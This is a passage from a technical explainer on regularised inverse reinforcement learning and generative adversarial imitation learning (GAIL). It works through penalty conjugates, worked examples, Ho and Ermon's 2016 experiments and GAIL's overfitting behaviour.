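The convex conjugate of the penalty ψ determines how closely the learner must match ρ̂. Take ψ(c) = ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute costs. Each pair with mismatch x and cost c contributes xc − ε|c| to the conjugate. If x lies between −ε and ε, the best choice is c = 0 and the contribution is zero. If |x| > ε, scaling up a c of the same sign as x increases the contribution without limit. The learner may therefore miss each recorded frequency by up to ε, but no more.

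| Penalty ψ(c) | Conjugate ψ*(x) | What the learner must do | Prior on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (taken as 0) | 0 if x = 0, otherwise ∞ | Match exactly | Flat |
| ε‖c‖₁ | 0 if every entry of x is between −ε and ε, otherwise ∞ | Stay inside a box around the data | Laplace |
| (α/2) Σ c² | Σ x² / (2α) | Pay for the squared mismatch | Normal |
| 0 if c is in a set C, otherwise ∞ | sup over c in C of Σ x c | Pay for the mismatch on the worst cost in C | Uniform on C |

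Before this correspondence was used in imitation learning, Dudík and colleagues proved it for maximum-entropy density estimation with any closed, proper convex penalty, unifying special cases that others had found. They showed that penalising the dual variables is equivalent to relaxing the matching constraints. Their dual variables are feature weights, whereas those in IRL are costs, so penalising costs relaxes the match between occupancy measures. The two problems are the same for a task with a single state and one decision. The policy is then a distribution p over actions, the optimal p for a cost c is proportional to exp(−c), and the IRL objective is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus ψ(c).

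Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the tolerance box to IRL. They looked for the distribution over trajectories closest to that of a baseline policy, while requiring each feature's discounted total to lie within εᵢ of its demonstrated average. The dual problem penalises each reward weight θᵢ by εᵢ|θᵢ|. They set εᵢ from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded samples strays from its expectation. In simulated car racing with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, their method recovered a reward close to the true one. The rival methods also differed in ways other than the tolerance, so the experiment does not isolate its effect.

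The reason a penalty of this kind limits overfitting takes three inequalities. Suppose every recorded frequency lies within ε of the true one. The average log loss of a cost c then differs between the recordings and the true expert by at most ε‖c‖₁, because the two averages differ only in the term Σpc. Let ĉ be the cost that minimises the recorded loss plus ε‖c‖₁, and let c* be any other cost. Then

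true loss of ĉ ≤ recorded loss of ĉ + ε‖ĉ‖₁
≤ recorded loss of c* + ε‖c*‖₁
≤ true loss of c* + 2ε‖c*‖₁.

Errors in the recorded frequencies cannot improve the fit of a small cost function by much. If some small cost function explains the expert's behaviour well, the penalised fit will do almost as well as that function on new data. For n features with values between 0 and 1 and m independent samples, Dudík and colleagues show that ε = √( ln(2n/δ) / (2m) ) is large enough for this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

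This choice of ε is very cautious. With three actions, four demonstrations and δ = 0.1, it gives ε = 0.72, a box so wide that the learner chooses at random. Reducing ε to 0.1 takes about 205 demonstrations. Dudík and colleagues also give a version that sets a separate tolerance for each feature according to its variance in the sample, which suits rare actions better. In their experiments they used the sample's standard deviation. This would be risky for imitation, because an action that never occurs in the sample has a sample variance of zero, so its tolerance would be zero and its cost infinite. The theorem avoids this by adding a small amount to the variance.

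### Four demonstrations of a three-way choice

A small example shows what the different penalties do. In a single state, the expert chooses once among three actions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In four demonstrations it takes the first action three times, the second once and the third never, which happens with probability 0.2. The recorded frequencies are therefore 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The entropy weight is 1.

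Without a penalty, the learner copies the recorded frequencies p̂. With the penalty ε‖c‖₁ and ε = 0.1, it chooses the most random policy whose probabilities are all within 0.1 of p̂. The first action drops to its lower limit of 0.65, the third rises to its upper limit of 0.10, and the second takes the remaining 0.25. With the squared penalty of strength α = 0.2, the learner minimises Σ p log p + 2.5 Σ (p − p̂)². At the minimum, log p + 5(p − p̂) must be the same for all three actions. The solution is about 0.598, 0.263 and 0.139, where the shared value is about −1.27.

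The fourth row below restricts the cost instead of penalising its size. The second and third actions must have the same cost, as they would if the only feature were "takes the first action". The distance in the last column is half the sum of absolute differences in probability.

| Penalty or restriction | Learned policy | Recovered cost | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert | Distance from the expert |
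|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.29, 1.39, ∞ | ∞ | 0.25 |
| ε‖c‖₁, ε = 0.1 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | −0.96, 0, 0.92 | 0.057 | 0.15 |
| (α/2) Σ c², α = 0.2 | 0.60, 0.26, 0.14 | −0.76, 0.06, 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| Equal costs for actions 2 and 3 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0, 1.79, 1.79 | 0.240 | 0.28 |
| Cost fixed at 0 (random choice) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.155 | 0.23 |

Both penalties on the size of the cost bring the learner closer to the expert. The infinite divergence in the first row exaggerates the improvement, since a single zero can cause it, but the last column also shows an improvement. By the measure in that column, copying the frequencies is slightly worse than choosing at random.

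The ε‖c‖₁ penalty helps even though the guarantee above does not apply here. The expert's first probability is 0.25 away from the recorded frequency, which puts the expert outside the penalty's box. Even where the guarantee does apply, it is weak on this problem. The smallest cost that explains the expert has ‖c‖₁ = 1.61, so with 205 demonstrations the theorem bounds the divergence by 2 × 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.32, while random choice already achieves 0.155. Lowering the bound to about 0.03 takes about 20,000 demonstrations.

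Restricting the cost to a feature that groups the second and third actions also removes the infinite cost, because the demonstration of the second action then counts for the third. But the expert treats these two actions very differently, and the learned policy is further from the expert's than random choice is.

The two successful penalties work partly because the expert is fairly random. If the expert always took the first action, four demonstrations would give frequencies of 1, 0 and 0, and copying them would be exactly right. The penalised learners would instead take the first action with probability 0.90 under ε‖c‖₁ and only about 0.76 under the squared penalty. Because a penalty that improves the result on one sample can worsen it on another, choosing its strength involves an assumption about how random the expert is.

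### The penalty as a prior

Bayesian statistics expresses this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before any data arrive. Maximum a posteriori estimation then chooses the value with the highest probability given the data. Altun and Smola (2006), in *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference via Convex Duality*, proved that the dual of approximate maximum-entropy estimation includes maximum a posteriori estimation as a special case. The penalty on the dual variables is the negative logarithm of the prior, up to a constant. A squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and ε‖c‖₁ to a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails and a sharp peak at zero. Because of this peak, ε‖c‖₁ set the cost of the second action to exactly zero.

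The strength of the prior depends on the number of demonstrations, m, because the IRL objective averages over demonstrations while the posterior sums over them. The prior is therefore proportional to exp(−mψ(c)). In the example, m = 4 and α = 0.2, so the squared penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1/(4 × 0.2) = 1.25 on each cost. If α stays at 0.2 while m grows to 400, the variance shrinks to 0.0125, as if having more data made us more certain, before seeing it, that all costs are near zero.

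Keeping the prior fixed means reducing the penalty weight ε in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. By the tolerance argument, ε should fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m, because sampling errors shrink at that rate. Going from four demonstrations to 400 would reduce ε from 0.1 to 0.001 under the first rule and to 0.01 under the second. The first rule gives the most probable cost if the prior is right, while the second gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true distribution is.

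The Bayesian reading also requires the IRL objective to be a log-likelihood, which on finite recordings holds only if transitions are deterministic. With the sticky door, the objective also includes the luck terms, so the penalised optimum is no longer the most probable cost. The penalty must then also limit how far the cost can be fitted to luck. With (α/2) Σ c², the gain from the cost in the earlier table grows with k and the penalty grows with k², so a best cost always exists. With ε‖c‖₁, both grow in proportion to k, so ε must be large enough for the box around the recording to contain a valid occupancy measure. Here ε must be at least 0.2, and at 0.2 the box contains the measure 0.5, 1.2, 0 and 0.3, in the order of the table.

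### What moves the learner away from the data

The conjugate ψ* allows the learner to deviate from the recorded frequencies but gives it no incentive to do so. In the three-action example, the incentive comes from the entropy term, because more random policies have higher entropy. If we multiply the entropy by a weight λ and use the squared penalty, the policy depends on λ and α only through their product λα.

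| Entropy weight λ | Learned policy with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.598, 0.263, 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 0.722, 0.244, 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 |

At λ = 0, the learner minimises only Σ (p − p̂)² / (2α). The minimum is at p = p̂ for every α, so strengthening the penalty does not change the policy. The same is true for any ψ whose conjugate is smallest only at zero mismatch, provided some policy can match the recordings exactly and nothing else in the objective favours a different one. The tolerance box's conjugate is instead zero throughout the box, so at λ = 0 all policies in the box tie, including the one that copies the data.

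Other terms can replace entropy, such as a penalty for deviating from a reference policy or a ψ centred on a non-constant guess about the cost. A policy network that cannot represent the recorded frequencies will also prevent the learner from matching them, as will stopping training early. These influences matter for GAIL because Ho and Ermon mostly trained it without the entropy term.

When no policy can match the recordings, the penalty affects the policy's occupancy measure even without entropy, but only by selecting the valid measure nearest to the recorded one. For the sticky door with the squared penalty and λ = 0, that measure is 0.57 for staying in the kitchen, 1.14 for trying to leave it, 0 for staying in the hall and 0.29 for leaving it. The number of visits to the hall is now consistent with how the door works, so it no longer reflects luck in the recording. The learner still tries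 to leave the kitchen two times out of three, as in the recording, and still never stays in the hall.

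## How does GAIL follow from one particular penalty?

A constant ψ lets the learner imitate the expert exactly, but it imposes one matching constraint per state-action pair, which is far too many in a large environment. Restricting the cost to weighted sums of a few features is practical, but unless someone chooses the features very carefully, the learner can match the expert on every feature and still behave differently. Ho and Ermon's GAIL penalty instead allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and it turns the search for the worst cost into training a classifier.

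### The penalty and its shape

The penalty is

ψ(c) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), with g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c),

if c is negative for every state-action pair, and +∞ otherwise. It is the expert's average of g, up to the factor 1/(1−γ).

For very negative costs, e^c is negligible and g is almost a straight line with slope −1, with g(−10) ≈ 10.00 and g(−3) ≈ 3.05. The curve reaches its minimum, 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, at c = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. It then rises without limit as the cost approaches zero, reaching 2.45 at c = −0.1 and 4.62 at c = −0.01. The slope, −1 + e^c/(1 − e^c), is zero when e^c = ½ and increases throughout, so g is convex.

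Zero is the upper limit for costs here, and the penalty is heavy when a cost function gives the expert's behaviour a cost close to that limit. The penalty also grows when that cost is extremely low, but only in proportion to how far below zero it is. Since g reaches its minimum at the same cost for every state-action pair, a constant cost minimises ψ. A perfect match therefore gives the lowest value of ψ*, as it did with the squared penalty.

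The weights ρ_E come from the demonstrations, so the penalty, unlike a fixed class of costs, changes with the dataset. In practice the weights are the recorded frequencies. A state-action pair missing from the recordings has weight zero, so its cost can take any negative value without affecting the penalty.

### From the penalty to a classifier

The conjugate of this penalty is easy to calculate because part of it cancels. For a single pair, the quantity to maximise is

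(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E g(c) = (ρ_π − ρ_E) c + ρ_E c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c).

Every negative number c is the logarithm of exactly one number D between 0 and 1. Substituting c = log D and adding up the pairs gives

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = sup over D of Σ [ ρ_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ].

This is the objective of a standard classification problem. A classifier, called the discriminator, receives state-action pairs from both the learner and the expert, and estimates the probability D that each pair came from the learner. It scores log D on a learner's pair and log(1 − D) on an expert's pair, so its average score is highest when its probabilities are accurate. The best cost function for the IRL problem is the logarithm of the best discriminator's output. A pair with D = 0.99 has a cost of −0.01, and a pair with D = 0.01 has a cost of −4.6.

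Ho and Ermon found the penalty by working backwards from the classifier. Let φ be any strictly decreasing convex loss, and let the classifier give each pair a score z. The loss is φ(z) for the learner's pairs and φ(−z) for the expert's. Define the cost as c = −φ(z) and the penalty on it as g(c) = −c + φ(−z). The same cancellation then makes the conjugate equal to minus the smallest achievable loss. The logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), gives GAIL's penalty, with D = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Other losses give other imitation methods.

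### The best classifier and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

For a fixed learner, the best D has a simple formula. The derivative of ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D) is ρ_π/D − ρ_E/(1 − D), which is zero at

D(s,a) = ρ_π(s,a) / ( ρ_π(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) ).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) had already derived this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces artificial data, such as images, and a second tries to tell them from real data. If only one of the two agents ever visits a state-action pair, the best D is 0 or 1. Neither value corresponds to an allowed cost, so the classifier can approach the optimum but not reach it.

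For the cleaning robot with a learner that chooses at random, the formula gives the following costs.

| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Random learner's occupancy | Best D | Cost log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Kitchen, switch | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Hall, stay | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Hall, switch | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.59 |

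The squared penalty ½ Σ c² gave leaving the kitchen three times the cost of either action in the hall, because it set costs by the difference between the learner's occupancy and the expert's. GAIL's cost depends only on the ratio of the two occupancies. The learner takes each of these three actions 1.25 times as often as the expert, so GAIL gives them all the same cost.

In terms of this ratio, the reward −log D is log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the same reward up to a constant. The reward is 0.69 for a pair that the expert and the learner visit equally often. It rises to 2.40 if the expert visits the pair ten times as often as the learner, but falls only to 0.10 if the learner visits it ten times as often as the expert. The reward never falls below zero, however much the learner overuses a pair.

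Substituting the best D back into the conjugate gives

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = ( D_JS − 2 log 2 ) / (1 − γ),

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, each rescaled to sum to 1. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's distribution from the average of the two, plus that of the expert's distribution from the same average. (Many authors, Goodfellow and colleagues among them, define it as half this sum.) For the random robot, D_JS is 0.016, and ψ* is −2.741 instead of its minimum of −2.773.

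*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that the square root of this divergence is a metric, so the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. GAIL therefore has the expert's exact behaviour as its target, unlike a method that compares a few features. The divergence is at most 2 log 2, even if the learner and the expert share no state-action pairs.

For small differences x in occupancy, ψ* exceeds its minimum by about Σ x²/(4ρ_E). For the random robot this approximation gives 0.031, and the exact excess is 0.032. Near a perfect match, GAIL's penalty thus behaves much like the squared penalty (α/2) Σ c², but with α set to 2ρ_E separately for each pair. On pairs that the expert rarely visits, α is small, so the cost has more freedom and the learner incurs a larger penalty for the same absolute error.

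With λ as the weight of the entropy term, and the constant and the factor 1/(1−γ) left out, GAIL's problem is

minimise over π: D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π).

If we keep the factor and set λ = 1, the robot's learner stays in the kitchen with probability 0.549 and in the hall with probability 0.493, very close to the 0.560 and 0.494 under the squared penalty. With λ = 0, the learner copies the expert exactly. The best classifier then outputs D = ½ for every pair, so the cost is the same for every pair, as with the squared penalty, but it equals −log 2 instead of zero.

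### How the algorithm works

In a large environment, neither the discriminator D nor the policy fits in a table, so GAIL represents each with a neural network and updates them in turn. In each round, GAIL first runs the current policy in the environment and records what it does. It then takes one gradient step on D's weights to increase the average of log D on the new recordings plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's.

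The policy moves next, with log D as its cost. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm estimates Q(s,a), the total discounted cost from that point on, and changes the policy's weights against the gradient

E_π[ ∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a) ] − λ∇H(π).

This makes an action less likely if it led to states and actions that the discriminator attributes to the learner. Even an action that looks like the expert's becomes less likely if it tends to lead to states the expert does not visit, which is how GAIL addresses the compounding errors of behavioural cloning.

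A GAN can avoid this kind of estimate by differentiating the discriminator's output directly with respect to the weights of the network that generated the data. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) explains that GAIL cannot do this because the learner's data also depend on the environment, which GAIL treats as a black box.

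Estimates of this gradient from sampled trajectories are very noisy. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) found that plain gradient steps made imitation with linear costs slow and sometimes caused it to diverge. They replaced those steps with TRPO, the method from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), and GAIL uses it too. TRPO minimises a local approximation of the expected cost, subject to a limit δ on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy and the new one.

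The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to calculate the step. For a small change Δ in the weights, the divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is a matrix estimated from the samples. If g is the gradient, the algorithm solves Fv = g for v and first tries the step √(2δ/(vᵀFv)) v, for which the approximate divergence equals the limit δ. It then shortens the step until the actual divergence is within the limit.

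GAIL takes only one discriminator step per round, so the policy never trains against the exact cost in the table above. Goodfellow and colleagues did not train the discriminator to completion in every round because the computation would be prohibitive and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset. GAIL's training procedure therefore limits how closely the cost fits the data, independently of ψ.

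### The link to generative adversarial networks

GAIL's objective without the entropy term is the GAN objective, with the expert's state-action pairs in place of real images and the learner's pairs in place of generated ones. GAN papers usually let D be the probability that an example is real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator is optimal only when it reproduces the data distribution exactly. They also used the objective's convexity in the generated distribution to prove that training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generated distribution changes by sufficiently small amounts. The convergence proof does not cover updates to a neural network's weights. In GAIL, the environment's flow constraints also limit which distributions the learner can produce.

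GAIL also shares a known difficulty with GANs. Early in training, the discriminator can identify almost all of the generator's output, so log D is nearly flat. For instance, two learner's pairs with D = 0.99 and D = 0.999 have costs of −0.010 and −0.001, a difference that provides little signal for training the policy. For GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to minimise −log(1 − D) instead. This keeps the same equilibrium but changes the two costs to 4.6 and 6.9.

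Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, reached GANs from IRL by a different route, which involves no penalty ψ. Their discriminator judges whole trajectories τ and has the fixed form

D(τ) = q(τ) / ( q(τ) + exp(−c(τ))/Z ),

where q(τ) is the probability that the learner produces τ, c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost, and Z is a normalising constant. Since q is known, training the discriminator means learning only c and Z.

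They showed that this training is equivalent to guided cost learning, an algorithm for maximum entropy IRL that estimates Z from sampled trajectories. The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the same sample-based estimate, and the loss then has the same gradient with respect to the cost as the IRL objective, provided the sampling weights are held fixed. The learner minimises the expected value of log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) = q(τ) Z exp(c(τ)), this equals

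E[ c(τ) ] + E[ log q(τ) ] + log Z,

which is the expected cost minus the entropy, plus a constant. The entropy term thus appears automatically, whereas GAIL has to add it separately.

The two discriminators also differ in whether they leave a usable cost after training. The fixed-form discriminator is optimal when exp(−c(τ))/Z equals the expert's distribution over trajectories, whatever the learner does, so its cost still describes the expert once the learner matches the expert perfectly. GAIL's discriminator lacks this structure, and Finn and colleagues point out that its cost cannot be recovered and that only the policy is useful afterwards. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) also notes that Ho and Ermon, who wanted only a policy, did not analyse the learned reward.

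### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small classic problems, which involve balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car). The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and in HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a simulated body learns to move forward. Humanoid, the largest, has 376 observed quantities and 17 action dimensions, and reinforcement learning without a model of the environment had only recently solved it. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies with TRPO on the true rewards.

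The datasets contained between 1 and 10 trajectories for the classic tasks, 4 to 18 for Reacher, 80 to 240 for Humanoid and 4 to 25 for the rest. The experiments compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods whose costs are weighted sums of fixed features. Feature expectation matching limits the length of the weight vector to 1, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning requires non-negative weights that sum to 1. Every method trained a policy network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and GAIL's discriminator had the same architecture.

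The table gives average returns for the smallest dataset on each MuJoCo task. Higher is better.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | 4463 | −494 | 734 | 1008 | 4516 |
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3571 | 51 | 3572 | 3065 | 3614 |
| Walker, 4 | 1 | 6717 | 32 | 3648 | 4946 | 4878 |
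| Ant, 4 | −70 | 4228 | 1612 | −2053 | −5744 | 3187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9575 | 1397 | 5093 | 5096 | 10201 |
| Reacher, 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | – | – | −67 |

GAIL's advantage was largest on HalfCheetah, where four demonstrations were enough for it to match the expert, while cloning did worse than random behaviour. On Ant, both linear-cost methods scored below the random policy with every dataset size. On Humanoid, their returns stayed near 5,000 even with 240 demonstrations, about half the expert's return. GAIL scored slightly above the expert on Humanoid, but the expert's return varied by about 1,750 from one trajectory to the next.

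Linear costs were sufficient on some tasks. Feature matching equalled the expert on Hopper, and the game-theoretic method slightly outperformed GAIL on Walker with four demonstrations. On the three classic tasks, several methods tied with perfect scores on Cartpole, and feature matching was slightly better than GAIL on Mountain Car with three of the four dataset sizes. These results contradict the preprint's claim that GAIL always beat the other methods on those tasks.

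Cloning did much better with more demonstrations. With 25, it scored 3,719 on HalfCheetah, 3,384 on Hopper and 3,236 on Ant. It also trained on less data than GAIL, because Ho and Ermon set aside 30% of each dataset to decide when to stop training it.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. It collected 1.5 million state-action pairs on each classic task, 10 million on Reacher, 25 million on each of the four mid-sized MuJoCo tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. The linear-cost methods used the same amounts, and behavioural cloning used none. On HalfCheetah, for example, GAIL learned from about 200 expert pairs and 25 million of its own. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO needed to learn the tasks from the true reward, and they suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time. *Adversarial Imitation Learning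 via Boosting* (2024) attributes the inefficiency to GAIL's reliance on fresh samples from the current policy.

In the preprint, the scores for the five locomotion tasks came from a single training run per dataset. For the conference version, Ho and Ermon repeated the experiments five to seven times on every task except Humanoid. They found that GAIL's scores varied very little between runs on the larger tasks.

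These results strongly suggest that GAIL imitates well from little data, but they are weak evidence that its penalty is the reason. GAIL differed from the linear-cost methods in its penalty and also in using a neural network for the cost, and Ho and Ermon did not train the same kind of network with any other penalty. The network's flexibility could therefore explain all of GAIL's advantage.

The experts were also computer programs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues later applied GAIL to human drivers, using 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a Los Angeles highway. Cloned policies predicted a car's movement about as well as GAIL's policies over short periods, but their errors accumulated. GAIL's policies followed the real trajectories more closely over longer periods and also did better on collisions, hard braking and leaving the road.

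Ho and Ermon used the entropy term on only one of the nine tasks, Reacher. The table below gives the average returns for three entropy weights.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL, λ = 0 | GAIL, λ = 0.001 | GAIL, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −32.4 | −46.7 |
| 11 | −6.2 | −6.1 | −6.6 | −9.3 |
| 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −5.7 | −5.0 |

With four demonstrations and no entropy term, GAIL did worse than a random policy, although its returns varied widely (standard deviation 89). Raising λ to 0.001 halved the average loss, a statistically significant improvement across training runs, but GAIL still did far worse than cloning. Raising λ to 0.01 gave worse results than 0.001 with 4 or 11 demonstrations, but better results with 18.

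We would expect an improvement on the smallest dataset if entropy counteracts overfitting, since nothing else in GAIL's objective draws the learner away from the recorded frequencies. But entropy also makes a policy explore more during training, and we cannot separate the two effects from these scores. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* cited the success on the other tasks at λ = 0 as a reason to drop the entropy term. Ho and Ermon did not report results for a positive λ on those tasks.

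## Does GAIL's own penalty prevent overfitting?

Ho and Ermon introduced a penalty on the cost so that the learner would not have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. GAIL's own penalty does little to achieve this, because it puts no weight on those pairs and only requires their costs to be negative.

The game pushes these costs up to zero because the best classifier gives D = 1 to any such pair that the learner visits, whether the action barely differs from a recorded one or is one that no expert would take.

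If some policy has exactly the recorded occupancy measure ρ̂ and the entropy weight λ is zero, the ideal solution is therefore still an exact copy of the recordings. The same is true of the constant ψ that Ho and Ermon rejected.

### The three-action example under GAIL's penalty

The expert in this example chooses once among three actions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the four demonstrations have frequencies p̂ of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Measured against these frequencies, the expert's own policy has a D_JS of 0.11 and a copy of the recordings has 0, so GAIL's objective without entropy prefers the copy to the expert. With entropy, the learner minimises

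Σ [ p log D + p̂ log(1 − D) ] + λ Σ p log p,

where D takes its best value for each action. Because D is already optimal, a small change in p(a) affects the first sum only through the factor p(a), and the derivative of that sum is log D(a). The entropy term contributes λ(log p(a) + 1). The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the minimum the quantity

log D(a) + λ log p(a)

has the same value, κ, for all three actions. For the third action log D is zero, which gives p₃ = exp(κ/λ). When λ = 1, the condition for each of the other two becomes p²/(p + p̂) = p₃, or

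p = ½ ( p₃ + √(p₃² + 4 p₃ p̂) ).

The three probabilities sum to 1 when p₃ is about 0.188. The table gives this solution and those for smaller entropy weights. Its last column gives the corresponding solutions for the squared penalty (α/2) Σ c² with α = 0.2.

| Entropy weight λ | GAIL's learned policy | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert | Distance from the expert | Third action under the squared penalty |
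|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.71, 0.29, 0.0005 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.001 | 0.75, 0.25, below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 69 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | ∞ | 0.25 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the learner under GAIL's penalty is closer to the expert than the learners under the squared penalty and the tolerance box, whose divergences were 0.046 and 0.057. But this amount of entropy suits a fairly random expert. If the expert always takes the first action, so that the recorded frequencies are 1, 0 and 0, the same condition gives that action a probability of only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

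At smaller weights, the protection disappears much faster than under the squared penalty. The squared penalty gives the third action a cost of p₃/α, which shrinks towards zero as the learner takes the action less often, so even a weak entropy term can keep some probability there. Under GAIL's penalty, the third action has a cost of 0 however rarely the learner takes it, and a well-matched action has a cost of about −log 2, so the difference stays at about 0.69. For small λ, κ is close to −log 2 and p₃ is roughly proportional to 2^(−1/λ), so p₃ about halves each time 1/λ rises by one.

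In the example, a weight of 0.001 has no practical effect on the final policy. The same weight helped GAIL on the smallest Reacher dataset. Better exploration during training is therefore a more natural explanation for that improvement than protection against overfitting. The comparison is loose, though, because Reacher's actions are continuous.

### The penalty keeps the game finite

GAIL's penalty does solve the other problem with a constant ψ, which is that IRL has no solution when no policy can match the recordings. Even in that case, GAIL's conjugate lies between −2 log 2/(1−γ) and 0, so the game has a finite value.

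The robot with the sticky kitchen door shows the difference. Its recording contains more visits to the hall than any policy could produce on average. With λ = 0, GAIL's learner has an occupancy of 0.51 for staying in the kitchen, 1.19 for trying to leave it, 0 for staying in the hall and 0.30 for leaving the hall. The objective is −2.738, against −2.773 for a perfect match. The learner now tries to leave the kitchen 70% of the time, compared with two thirds in the recording, which partly makes up for the missing visits to the hall. Some of the recording's luck therefore still affects the policy, and the learner still never stays in the hall.

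A finite penalty for mismatch may matter most with human demonstrations. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. In two of these, the demonstrations came from a person using a simulated hand to open a door or hammer a nail. The person could stop at any time, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly.

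GAIL's reward, −log D, worked best on these two tasks. With demonstrations from trained programs, the best reward was log(1 − D) − log D, which corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner from the expert. That divergence is infinite if the learner visits even one state that the expert never visits. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded, helps when the learner has to compromise, but they caution against generalising from two tasks.

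### Divergence between samples and divergence between populations

In continuous spaces, the ideal version of GAIL fails. If a policy spreads its probability smoothly over a range of torques, its chance of repeating a recorded torque exactly is zero. An unrestricted classifier can then separate its actions from the recorded ones perfectly, so D_JS has its maximum value of 2 log 2. D_JS is therefore the same for the expert's own policy as for random behaviour, if both are smooth in this sense.

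Only a policy that replays recorded actions exactly can score better than the most random policy available. An entropy term with any positive weight λ rules out exact replay, because the entropy of a continuous distribution falls to minus infinity as it concentrates on single points. The ideal learner is therefore the most random policy unless λ = 0, in which case it replays the recordings as far as the environment allows.

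The same difficulty was already known for GANs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a high-dimensional normal distribution and a finite sample from it is as large as it can be. When samples are compared, a generator that has learned the true distribution therefore looks wrong, while one that has memorised the training examples looks perfect. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, fails in a similar way unless the sample is impractically large.

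Real discriminators are not unrestricted, though. Arora and colleagues defined the neural net distance, which allows only discriminators from a fixed class of networks. In its simplest form it is

d_F(μ,ν) = sup over D in F of | E_μ[D] − E_ν[D] |.

They proved that if the networks in F have p parameters, about p/ε² samples from each distribution are enough to estimate this distance to within ε, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. This works because such a class contains a limited number of substantially different discriminators, and with enough data the sample average is accurate for all of them at once. The result also covers objectives like GAIL's, but only if the logarithm is replaced with a bounded version such as log(δ + (1 − δ)D).

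This does not explain GAIL's results on small datasets. A discriminator with two hidden layers of 100 units has about 12,600 parameters on HalfCheetah, where the state and action together have 23 dimensions. The smallest dataset for that task had about 200 expert pairs. Unless its unspecified constant is tiny, the theorem requires many more pairs than parameters, but GAIL had about 60 times as many parameters as pairs.

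Arora and colleagues showed that a discriminator with p parameters can't reliably distinguish a distribution from a sample of about p/ε² points drawn from it. A small discriminator therefore doesn't force the learner to memorise the recordings, but it also wouldn't detect memorisation if it happened.

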